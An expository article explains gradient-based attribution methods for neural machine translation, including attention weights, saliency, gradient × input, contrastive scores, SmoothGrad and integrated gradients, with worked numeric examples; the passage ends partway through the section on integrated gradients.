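# Gradient-based attribution in neural machine translation

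## Translation models and the question of which words mattered

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on text, traditionally large collections of sentences paired with human translations. Attribution methods estimate how much each input word contributed to each output word. Gradient-based methods use derivatives, which measure how strongly the score of an output word responds to a small change in the numbers that represent an input word. Researchers use these estimates to trace translation errors and to link words with their translations.

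The German sentence "Gestern kam Anna an" is, word for word, "yesterday came Anna on". The verb is "ankommen", to arrive, which German grammar splits here, with "kam" in second place and "an" at the end. "Anna arrived yesterday" is a good translation, and "Yesterday Anna arrived" is about as good.

### How the model writes a sentence

Most research on attribution in translation concerns the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. It processes text as tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. For example, the German-English model examined in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) split the surname "Burtone" into "bur", "t" and "one". The original English-German Transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens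 shared by both languages. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers (512 in the original), and adds a second list that marks the token's position in the sentence.

The embeddings of the source sentence go into the encoder, which has six layers in the original Transformer. Each layer applies self-attention, in which every position computes weights over all positions in the sentence and takes in a weighted sum of their vectors. The vector at "kam" can therefore pick up information from "an", which changes the verb's meaning from "came" to "arrived". The encoder outputs one vector per source token, each incorporating information from the rest of the sentence.

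The decoder produces the translation from left to right, one token at a time. Its input is the prefix, the part of the translation that exists so far. Self-attention works here too, but a mask keeps each position from seeing later ones. The decoder also has cross-attention, which brings in the source. In one attention head, at output step $t$,

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

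The query $q_t$ comes from the decoder's current state. The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ come from the encoder's vector at source position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the key. The attention weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ are positive and add up to one over the source positions. The head's output is $z_t$. Each layer of the original model ran eight such heads in parallel.

At the top of the decoder a final matrix turns the last vector into logits, one unbounded score $\ell_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

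$$P(w \mid \text{prefix}, \text{source}) = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If, at the first step, when the prefix holds only a start marker, "Anna" has a logit of 3.0 and "Yesterday" has one of 2.3, then "Anna" is about twice as probable ($e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$), regardless of the other tokens' logits. If the system picks "Anna", it adds that token to the prefix and runs the decoder again, repeating until the decoder produces an end marker. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step. Many systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and returns the best complete one, so a token in the final text may not have been the most probable at its step.

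Large language models translate without a separate encoder. As Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) set out in *Beyond Decoder-only*, the prompt, the source sentence and the translation form a single sequence, which one stack of layers processes using masked self-attention and no cross-attention. The words of the instruction ("Translate into English") are therefore also inputs whose influence can be considered when explaining the output. And because no position can attend to later ones, the vector at "kam" cannot contain information about "an", so information about the complete verb can only be found at "an" or later.

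Language models now dominate the field. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the main annual translation competition that covers all 23 translation directions and uses language models both to generate candidate translations and to choose among them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes encoder-decoder models as still useful for tasks with a clear split between input and output. The founding work on attribution in translation dates from 2017 to 2022 and almost always used small encoder-decoder models, so its results come from a kind of system that few competition entrants would build today.

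### The attribution map

An attribution map is a table with one number for each pair of input token and output token. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, put source tokens in the rows and target tokens in the columns. For the sentence about Anna, with invented numbers and without the punctuation, a map might look like this:

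| | Anna | arrived | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestern | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| kam | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| an | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Each column covers one decision of the decoder. The middle column attributes "arrived" mostly to the two halves of the German verb. A fuller map would also have rows for the prefix, because the model had already produced "Anna" when it chose "arrived", and that word may have influenced the choice. The values in each column here add up to one, but this is a choice of presentation. Many methods return numbers on no fixed scale, some of them negative, which researchers then rescale. Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescale every column to run from 0 to 1.

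To compute a map, the researcher must also choose a translation to explain. In free decoding, the model produces the translation and the researcher explains it. In force decoding, the researcher supplies a translation, usually a human one, feeds it to the decoder word by word as the prefix, and explains the probability that the model gives to each next word. If the human translation were "Yesterday Anna arrived", the researcher would explain "Yesterday" at the first step, even though the model gave "Anna" a higher probability.

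Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used both force decoding and free decoding and described a drawback of each. Force decoding is convenient for testing because it can use collections in which people have linked the words of the two languages by hand. But it can force the model through words to which it assigns low probability, and the resulting explanations may be noisy. Free decoding uses the model's real output, but nobody has linked the words of that output by hand, so Ding and colleagues had to build their reference links with an automatic tool. Free decoding is the better choice for finding the cause of a mistranslation, since the mistake appears only in the model's own output.

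### Why attention weights do not settle the matter

Cross-attention seems to provide an attribution map without extra computation. At every output step, it assigns a positive number to each source token, and researchers have often read those numbers as importance scores.

Ding and colleagues object that the attention weights are computed before the model scores any output word. At the first step of the example, the decoder forms its queries from the start marker, computes the weights, collects the weighted sum from the encoder, and only at the end converts the result into logits for the entire vocabulary. The same weights feed the scores of "Anna" and "Yesterday", so they explain both words identically, even though "Anna" translates the third word of the source and "Yesterday" the first. Ding and colleagues conclude that an ideal method must adapt to the output token being explained, whether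 or not the model ranked that token highest.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's test data include a German sentence that opens with "Herr Kommissar". Their model's translation began with "Mr", and the human reference began with "Commissioner". A reader would link "Mr" to "Herr" and "Commissioner" to "Kommissar", but both English words are candidates for the first step, before the model has generated any output, so every attention weight is the same for both.

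Better training does not remove the objection, because it concerns the order of computation. It holds for decoder-only models too, since their self-attention also runs before the next token exists. Some researchers avoid it by reading the weights one step later, when the chosen token has become part of the decoder's input. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report that this gives cleaner links between words but explains the output less well, as one would expect of weights computed after the choice. Gradients avoid the problem because they are calculated backwards from the score of a particular token.

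The formula above also multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large $\alpha_{t,j}$ on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a German-English Transformer five times from different random starting points, and found that the network learned to shrink the value vector of the source's end marker or, in one run, its final full stop. When most of the attention lands on that token, the decoder receives hardly anything from the source and relies on the prefix. Someone reading only the raw weights would wrongly conclude that this token was the most important in the sentence.

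Ferrando and Costa-jussà still consider attention well suited to interpretation, because the weight on these empty tokens regulates how much the model relies on the source and how much on its own prefix. This supports using attention to measure reliance on source versus prefix, provided one knows which token the model has emptied, but it doesn't show which source word mattered. Even the weight on an ordinary token is ambiguous, because the encoder has already mixed information across positions. Attention to "kam" may well retrieve information that came from "an".

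Other researchers changed the attention weights directly. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) started the debate over whether these weights explain a model's output, using text classifiers whose output often barely changed when the weights were shuffled. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to a German-English recurrent model, an older type that processes a sentence word by word. For each output token separately, they shuffled the learned weights, made them all equal, or deleted only the largest one, then checked whether the model still produced the same token.

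The model produced the same token under at least one replacement set of attention weights for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "is", and for 21% of content words. The test tried only three replacements, so these shares are lower bounds. In one sentence, the model still wrote "accessible" after all attention was removed from "verfügbar", the German word for it, and the focus was moved to "alle" ("everyone").

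The gap between content words and function words matters as much as the headline figure. For roughly four content words in five, none of the three replacements preserved the output. When Moradi and colleagues set all attention to zero, no content words stayed the same, and the only function words that did were commas. When they kept only the largest weight, 83% of the content words stayed the same. So this model did depend on attention for its content words, and the source position with the largest weight was often enough to produce the word. The weights explain very little about function words, and a user who sees only the weights cannot tell whether they explain a given word.

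### Words, parts and contents

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the question of which words mattered from other questions about the inside of a model that are easily confused with it. Input attribution, applied to the token "arrived", gives a number to each of "Gestern", "kam", "Anna" and "an". Component attribution gives numbers to parts of the network, such as an attention head or a neuron (one coordinate of a hidden vector). Information decoding examines what a hidden vector contains, such as whether the verb's tense can be read out from the vector at "kam". Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property like part of speech from the hidden vector.

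Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A probe may recover the past tense from a vector that plays no part in the choice of "arrived". An attention head may be indispensable for the sentence even though no single source word stands out. The questions are easier to confuse because gradients can score both words and components. Studies of neurons, however, have relied more on correlation and on ablation, which means switching a part off.

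### Plausible maps and faithful maps

The table above is plausible, but it doesn't describe any model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The two can differ even for ordinary words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that when their model produced the phrase "ladies and gentlemen", its prediction of "gentlemen" relied heavily on the prefix, especially "ladies". A bilingual reader would have pointed to "Kollegen" in the German source, so a map that satisfied this reader would have misdescribed the model.

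Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or human-made answer keys. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Wrong outputs also need explaining as much as right ones, but an answer key contains only what the model should have done. By this standard, a comparison with hand-made word links primarily measures plausibility, although papers often present it as a test of interpretation in general.

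Tests of faithfulness interfere with the model, for example by erasing the words that an attribution map ranks highest and measuring how much the model's performance drops. Researchers who measure the quality of the whole translation have mostly used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the output shares with a human reference translation. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that even BLEU's learned successors no longer track human ratings well for current systems, and relies on a large language model as judge.

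Erasure also relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They do not endorse it, and the German words "kam" and "an" show why. Without "an" the verb means "came", and without "kam" there is no verb. The meaning "arrived" comes from the two words together, so a table with one number per source word cannot represent it.

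Every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can find inputs on which any given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think collecting these counterexamples has become unproductive. They want faithfulness judged by degree, and the degree may differ between models, tasks and even sentences.

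## The gradient at the input words

Given the source "Gestern kam Anna an" and the prefix "Anna", a model might assign "arrived" a probability of 0.60. The gradient of this probability gives its rate of change with respect to every coordinate of every input embedding. Saliency is the general name for importance scores computed from this gradient. Researchers took the idea from image classification, where a saliency map highlights the pixels to which a class's score is most sensitive.

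The mathematics is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by a straight one near a chosen point. Let $S(x)$ be the target score, the single number to be explained, and let $x_0$ hold the actual embeddings of the sentence. Then for embeddings $x$ close to $x_0$,

$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + \nabla S(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

With four source tokens and 512 coordinates per embedding, $x$ and the gradient $\nabla S(x_0)$ each have 2,048 coordinates. In the approximation, each coordinate contributes its change times its slope, independently of the others. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used this expansion to explain sentiment classifiers and a network that reproduces its input sentence. Ding and colleagues, who brought it to translation, state the assumption behind it. They assume that an input that matters for small changes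 around the actual sentence also matters overall, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

### From the output word back to the embeddings

Computing one column of an attribution map takes a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model processes the source and the prefix, and the software stores the intermediate values. The researcher then picks an output token, say "arrived", and a target score for it, such as its probability. The backward pass starts from that score and applies the chain rule layer by layer, through the decoder and the encoder, down to the embeddings. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the model's weights, but attribution leaves the weights fixed and uses only the derivatives at the embeddings.

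The backward pass produces one vector per source token, with the same number of dimensions as the token's embedding. The researcher must still reduce each vector to one number. Each output token has its own target score and needs its own backward pass, so a translation of 20 tokens takes 20 backward passes.

The alternative is to erase each input token in turn and run the model again. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, point out that erasure measures directly what gradients only approximate, but usually takes more computation. It clearly does for a single prediction, where one backward pass covers all the input tokens. The difference is smaller for the full map of a finished translation, because one forward pass with an input token erased scores every output token and so fills that input token's whole row.

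### One number per word

Write $g_i$ for the gradient at source token $i$, $e_i$ for its embedding and $d$ for the number of coordinates. Three reductions are common:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} |g_{i,k}| \qquad\qquad \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} g_{i,k}^2} \qquad\qquad g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_{i,k}\, e_{i,k}$$

Li and colleagues use the mean absolute gradient, on the left. Yin and Neubig sum the absolute values instead (the L1 norm), which gives the same ranking because all embeddings have the same number of dimensions. The L2 norm, in the middle, gives more weight to a few large coordinates. The dot product, on the right, is gradient × input, the only one of these scores that can be negative.

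Two invented words with two-dimensional embeddings show how much the choice can matter:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.3, −0.2) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Embedding | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.5, −1.0) |
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| L2 norm | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.50 |

For word A, gradient × input is 0.3 × 1.0 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.20. For word B, it is −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = −0.50. Both norms rank B first because the score is more sensitive to changes in B. Gradient × input ranks A first because A's current embedding pushes the score up and B's pushes it down. The order reverses only because of the sign, so ranking by absolute value puts B first again.

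Ding and colleagues found the same thing in a real translation. A German source sentence contained "nur" ("only"), which the English reference left untranslated. They computed both kinds of map for a convolutional German-English model and smoothed them the same way. The mean absolute gradient gave "nur" a high score for several English words, including "should". Gradient × input gave it a negative or small positive score at every step, with a large negative score at "should".

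The signed score is clearly better here for linking words with their translations, because people link a word only to the source words that support it, and "nur" lowered the probability of "should". The unsigned score still correctly showed that "nur" affected the prediction, perhaps because the model gave a higher probability to translating "nur" at that point. Ding and colleagues consider unsigned scores sufficient for error analysis.

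### Why multiply by the embedding?

Ding and colleagues derive gradient × input from the way a model looks up its words. Represent a source word $s$ by a vector $z$ with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 at $s$ and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this one-hot vector by the embedding matrix $W$, which has one row per word, picks out the row $W_s$, the embedding of $s$. (Real systems skip the multiplication and fetch the row directly.) The entries of $z$ now resemble pixels, since each records how strongly one word is present. The saliency of the word is then the derivative of the output probability $p$ with respect to its own entry. Because $e = \sum_v z_v W_v$, raising $z_s$ moves the embedding in the direction $W_s$, and the chain rule gives

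$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_s} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial e} \cdot \frac{\partial e}{\partial z_s} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial e} \cdot W_s$$

which is the gradient at the embedding times the embedding. The analogy with pixels breaks down at the zeros. A black pixel can carry information about an image, whereas a zero in $z$ only records that the source word is some other word. Ding and colleagues therefore discard the derivatives at all the zero entries.

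The Taylor expansion also leads to this formula. Yin and Neubig define a token's erasure score as the target score with the full input minus the target score with that token's embedding set to zero. Moving the embedding from $e_i$ to zero changes the linear approximation by $-g_i \cdot e_i$, so gradient × input is a first-order estimate of the erasure score. In the example, the target score should fall by about 0.20 without word A and rise by about 0.50 without word B. The gradient norm instead measures how fast the score could change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction, which need not be towards zero or any other word's embedding.

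Depending on the implementation, repeated words can make an attribution map wrong without anyone noticing. In "Anna sieht die Frau und die Katze" ("Anna sees the woman and the cat"), both occurrences of "die" use the same row of the embedding matrix, and backpropagation sums the gradients from every use of a row. If the first "die" should get 0.40 for some output word and the second −0.10, both will get 0.30. Ding and colleagues avoid this by making a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence.

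### Two scores under one name

Gradient × input has a second meaning. Nourbakhsh and colleagues multiply each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the embedding, but take the L2 norm of the products instead of adding them. For word A the products are 0.3 and −0.1, with a norm of 0.32. For word B they are −0.2 and −0.3, with a norm of 0.36. B again scores higher, but its score no longer has a minus sign. A reader who finds "input × gradient" in a paper has to check how the paper combines the dimensions before assuming that the sign of the score is meaningful.

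Unsigned attribution scores don't show whether a source word made the model's output more or less likely. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a multilingual model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", with "zijn" ("his") where "haar" ("her") belonged. In the input × gradient map for "zijn", whose values are all positive, "her" has the highest score of any source word, at 0.21, while "teacher" gets 0.03. "Her" may have made a possessive pronoun in general more likely, or it may have made the masculine one less likely, but not by enough to prevent the error. The scores don't show which of these happened, and that is the main thing someone tracing the error needs to know.

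The evidence is mixed on which reduction works best. In a preliminary study for *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) found a vector norm much worse than gradient × input with the sign kept. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared the L2 norm with a plain average over dimensions and report that the norm always did better. Averaging the products of gradient and embedding gives the dot product divided by $d$, so if "always" includes gradient × input, the norm also beat the signed score. However, Ding and Koehn checked whether a grammatically relevant noun outranked an irrelevant one, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked how much the map helped a second model to translate. Giving a high score to a word with a strong negative influence counts as a mistake in the noun test, but that score may still be useful to a model in training.

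### Which score to explain

The target score can be the probability of the output token, its log-probability or its logit. Ding and colleagues differentiate the probability, and Yin and Neubig give the logit as their example. The three gradients are closely related:

$$\nabla \log P(w) = \nabla \ell_w - \sum_v P(v)\, \nabla \ell_v, \qquad\qquad \nabla P(w) = P(w)\, \nabla \log P(w)$$

The equation on the right shows that the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by a positive factor, which is the same for every source token. Both gradients therefore rank the source tokens identically, and their maps are the same once each column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, a probability map has much smaller numbers in the columns of unlikely tokens.

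Moving to the logit changes more. Take the first output step again, where "Anna" has a logit of 3.0 and "Yesterday" one of 2.3, and suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary contains only these two words, so that "Anna" has a probability of 0.67. Let the source word "Gestern" have a gradient × input of 0.40 on the logit of "Anna" and 1.40 on the logit of "Yesterday", and let the source word "Anna" have 1.20 and 0.30. Then the possible target scores give:

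| Target score | Gestern | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Anna" | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Log-probability of "Anna" | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "Anna" | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| Logit of "Anna" minus logit of "Yesterday" | −1.00 | 0.90 |

"Gestern" supports "Anna" in the logit row but opposes it in every other row. Both results are correct, because "Gestern" raises the logit of "Anna" somewhat but raises the rival's logit by more, so the probability of "Anna" falls. Since only differences between logits affect the output, a source word can have a positive score in a logit map merely because it raises the logits of all the candidates equally, which doesn't change the translation. This is a good reason to prefer log-probabilities or differences of logits, at least when the question is why the model chose one word over the others.

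### Why this word instead of that one?

The bottom row of the table is a contrastive score. Yin and Neubig subtract the score of a rival token $f$ from that of the chosen token $w$ before taking the gradient, and then reduce the vector as before:

$$g_i^{*} = \nabla_{e_i}\,(\ell_w - \ell_f)$$

With log-probabilities in place of logits the result is the same, because the softmax denominator cancels. With probabilities it does not cancel.

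Their motivation is that a language model settles many things at once when it picks a token, including part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and an ordinary map mixes the evidence for all of them. The formula for the log-probability bears this out. Since the probabilities add up to one, it can be rewritten as

$$\nabla \log P(w) = \sum_v P(v)\,(\nabla \ell_w - \nabla \ell_v)$$

so a log-probability map is the average of all possible contrasts, each weighted by the probability of the rival.

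"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" opens with an example in which the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A plain gradient × input map highlights "from", which rules out every verb form without "-ing" but does not explain why the model chose "barking". When the map contrasts "barking" with "crying", it highlights "dog", and when it contrasts "barking" with "walking", it highlights "stop".

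Yin and Neubig extend this to translation with gradients over both the source and the prefix. In one example, a MarianMT model is translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today". It has produced "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et" and must now choose a pronoun. French "vase" is masculine, so "il" is correct. The plain map for "il" highlights the English "vase". The contrastive map against the feminine "elle" also highlights "nouveau vase" in the prefix, where the adjective shows the gender. In another example, the model continues "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" with the polite "votre" for "your". The plain map highlights only English words, which do not mark politeness, while the contrastive map against the familiar "ton" highlights the polite forms "Vous" and "pouvez".

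These are two of five examples, one for each kind of ambiguity, and Yin and Neubig did not measure how often the method works across a larger set of translations. Their scores come from English language models, tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where "Katherine" should decide the choice. A score of 1 means the deciding word always ranks first in the map, and lower scores mean it ranks further down. On this construction, gradient × input for GPT-2 scored 0.47, well below the 0.72 for random numbers, and the contrastive version scored 0.79. But where the deciding word comes right before the prediction, as in "this mouse", the plain version scored 0.98 and the contrastive one only 0.51. Across constructions, the contrastive version mostly improved more on the plain one the further away the deciding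 word was. This makes it promising for pronouns and politeness, where the evidence can be far back.

The gain for human readers was small. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability, in 4,000 trials. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability, they were right only 52% of the time even with the contrastive maps, which is close to chance. Such maps may therefore be of limited use for diagnosing translation errors.

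Subtracting two finished maps gives the same result as computing a contrastive map when the maps use the dot product, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. With norms, the results can differ. Suppose a source word has the gradient (0.3, −0.2) for "she" and (−0.3, 0.2) for "he". The two norms are equal, so subtracting them gives zero. But the gradient of the difference is (0.6, −0.4), with a norm of 0.72, so the word strongly affects the choice between "she" and "he".

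Sarti and colleagues subtracted maps based on L2 norms in a study of gender bias. Turkish "o" means "he", "she" or "it", and a Turkish-English model had to translate "O bir ..." ("He/She is a ...") with 49 different occupations. It chose "she" for only five. They then forced the model to produce both "She is ..." and "He is ..." and compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The difference in probability between the two pronouns followed that share fairly well, with a rank correlation of −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference in gradient norm at the occupation word did not follow it (0.00), although only the occupation varied between the sentences. Cancellation between norms could partly explain this.

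### From word pieces to words and sentences

Gradient methods score tokens, but readers usually want scores for words. Suppose the three pieces of "Burtone" have gradient × input scores of 0.20, −0.10 and 0.30 for some output token. Their sum, 0.40, is the linear estimate of the effect of erasing the whole name, so summing is the natural choice for signed scores. There is no equally natural choice for norms. Summing them favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, and averaging them can hide one important piece among unimportant ones. The order of merging pieces and embedding dimensions also matters, because the norm of a sum is generally smaller than the sum of the norms. Sarti and colleagues recommend merging the pieces first, although in their Turkish study they used only the first token of occupations that had several, such as "bilim insanı" ("scientist").

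If an output word has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs, so adding those tokens' columns in a signed log-probability map gives the attribution for the whole word. The same works for a complete output. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses the summed log-probability of an entire answer as a single target score. This gives one number per input token and avoids a separate calculation for each output token. The paper's Llama models answered multiple-choice questions, but the definition is not specific to that task.

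For a translation, however, the sum hides which source word belongs to which output word. A source word that raises the probability of one output word and lowers that of another may get a score near zero. Uncertain output tokens also tend to dominate the total, because the log-probability of a token the model is almost sure of has a gradient close to zero.

### Inseq

Inseq, a Python library from Sarti and colleagues, handles most of these steps without custom code, for both encoder-decoder and decoder-only text-generating models. A user can choose a model and a method, pass in a sentence and display the map in three lines of code. The library computes the map token by token, with free or forced decoding, and the user decides whether the map includes the prefix. It offers gradient × input and several other gradient methods, as well as attention weights and methods that mask parts of the input.

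Users can also choose the target score. Besides the probability, the 2023 version has built-in options such as the entropy of the model's prediction and the difference in probability between two contrasting outputs, and users can add their own functions. Separate components merge word pieces, combine embedding dimensions and subtract one map from another. The library can also process whole datasets, and it accepts models compressed to 8-bit numbers, which makes larger models practical to run. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used it in 2026 to extract maps from two translation models with eight different methods.

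Inseq is convenient, but a default setting for the target score or the aggregation can determine how the words are ranked without the user having thought about it. Inseq also has no built-in test of whether a map is faithful or plausible. Sarti and colleagues acknowledge this, ask users to validate results case by case, and advise against using the explanations in high-risk settings or showing them to end users.

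### Where the plain gradient fails

Ding and colleagues name two weaknesses of the gradient. It describes only how the target score responds to small changes in the actual embeddings, so in a highly non-linear model it may be a poor guide to what happens when a word changes or disappears. It can also be zero at an input that matters, if the score has already levelled off.

Li and colleagues found a limitation of first derivatives in a simple recurrent network that classified the sentiment of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The saliency map put all the weight on the second clause and none on "I hate the movie". Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. The negative classification must therefore have come from the first clause. Li and colleagues conclude that first derivatives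 are only a rough approximation and may not be enough for highly non-linear cases.

Saturation, or levelling off, is easiest to see in a toy model. In "zwei Katzen" ("two cats"), both "zwei" and the ending of "Katzen" show that the English noun must be plural. Suppose the score for the plural is $\min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ is the evidence from "zwei" and $b$ the evidence from "Katzen", and both equal 1. The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either value does not affect the score. The gradient and gradient × input are therefore zero for both words, although removing both words would lower the score from 1 to 0. Erasing one word at a time would also miss their effect, because the remaining word is enough to keep the score at 1.

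The softmax adds a milder form of saturation. The gradient of a token's log-probability is a sum of contrasts with rival tokens, each weighted by the rival's probability. When the token's probability reaches 0.999, those weights total only 0.001, so the gradient shrinks. This affects a whole column at once and need not change the ranking within it, but it makes columns hard to compare, and rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1 hides the problem. Logits and contrastive logit scores avoid this effect, but not the saturation inside the network.

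Ding and Koehn measured how much these problems matter in practice, using English language models and gradient × input for the word scores. After a beginning such as "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular, to match "consultant". They replaced the model's final layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, so that the verb's meaning would not interfere. A map of word scores passed if the highest-scoring noun had the same grammatical number as the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. A similar test covered the gender of pronouns. Guessing would pass about half the time.

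With the plain gradient, an LSTM (a type of recurrent model) passed between 29% and 45% of the cases, depending on the test set, which is worse than guessing. A Transformer passed between 55% and 78%. In translation, however, Ding and colleagues found that the Transformer's plain gradient × input maps were extremely noisy and linked words less well than those of their recurrent and convolutional models. The plain gradient may therefore work for one kind of model or task and fail for another. Most later work replaces the single gradient with an average over several points, as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do.

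## SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

SmoothGrad averages gradients over points scattered around the input sentence. Integrated gradients averages them along a line from an input without information to the sentence.

### Averaging over noisy copies

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) studied image classifiers, whose saliency maps often look speckled. They conjectured that the speckles appear because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, in which case a local average would be more informative than the value at any one point. In one test, they changed an image too slightly for people to notice, and the model still classified it correctly, but the derivatives at the pixel they were tracking changed considerably. They allow that the speckles might instead accurately reflect what the network does.

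For translation, the algorithm for one output token goes like this:

1. Look up the embeddings of the source tokens.
2. Add to every coordinate a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Run the model on the noisy embeddings and compute the gradient of the target score.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients, and average them.

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla_{e_i} S(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

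The dot product of $\bar g_i$ with the embedding $e_i$ is a smoothed gradient × input score. If the score is a norm instead, gradients that point in opposite directions cancel only if we average them before taking the norm.

Ding and colleagues added the noise to the embeddings, rather than to the one-hot vectors, to give each word more randomness. They used σ = 0.15 and 30 samples, which they tuned on 30 German-English sentences with the Transformer and then kept for every other model and language pair. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% and saw little change beyond 50 samples, but their percentage is σ divided by the range of the pixel values, whereas Ding and colleagues' 0.15 is σ itself. In 512 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.15 has a typical length of $0.15 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 3.4$. That is small compared with an embedding of length 20 but more than three times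 the length of an embedding of length 1, so the setting may not carry over to a model whose embeddings have a different scale.

Ding and colleagues show how the noise level changes the Transformer's map of one German-English sentence. Without noise, "wir" had a very low score for its translation "we", and at σ = 0.15 it ranked first. With weaker noise, the copies stayed too close to the original sentence for the average to pick up anything new. With stronger noise, they were so far from it that the word links were almost random. Noise also spread each column more evenly over the source words, raising the columns' entropy from 1.91 without noise to 2.63 at σ = 0.05, 2.76 at 0.15 and 2.85 at 0.3. The values at 0.15 and 0.3 are too close for entropy alone to show that σ = 0.3 was too much.

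The change at "wir" suggests that SmoothGrad does more than remove speckles, since the noisy copies also show how the model behaves some distance from the original sentence. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is so non-linear that its gradient at the original sentence is nearly always unreliable. SmoothGrad improved the Transformer's word links more than any other model's.

The copies can also fall outside the range of inputs the model was trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle in smoothed image maps to samples that leave the valid range of pixel values. The problem should be worse for text, because the only valid inputs are isolated vectors, one per token, so almost no noisy copy corresponds to a sentence.

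### Integrating from a reference input

Integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It needs a reference input $x'$, which stands for missing information. The method follows the straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies each coordinate of the average by the distance that this coordinate travelled:

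$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

Here $k$ runs over the coordinates of all the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum over its own coordinates. In practice, a sum over $m$ steps replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x) \approx (x_k - x'_k)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \tfrac{r}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}$$

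With an all-zero reference and a single step, this is gradient × input.

The main attraction of the method is a property called completeness:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_k(x) = S(x) - S(x')$$

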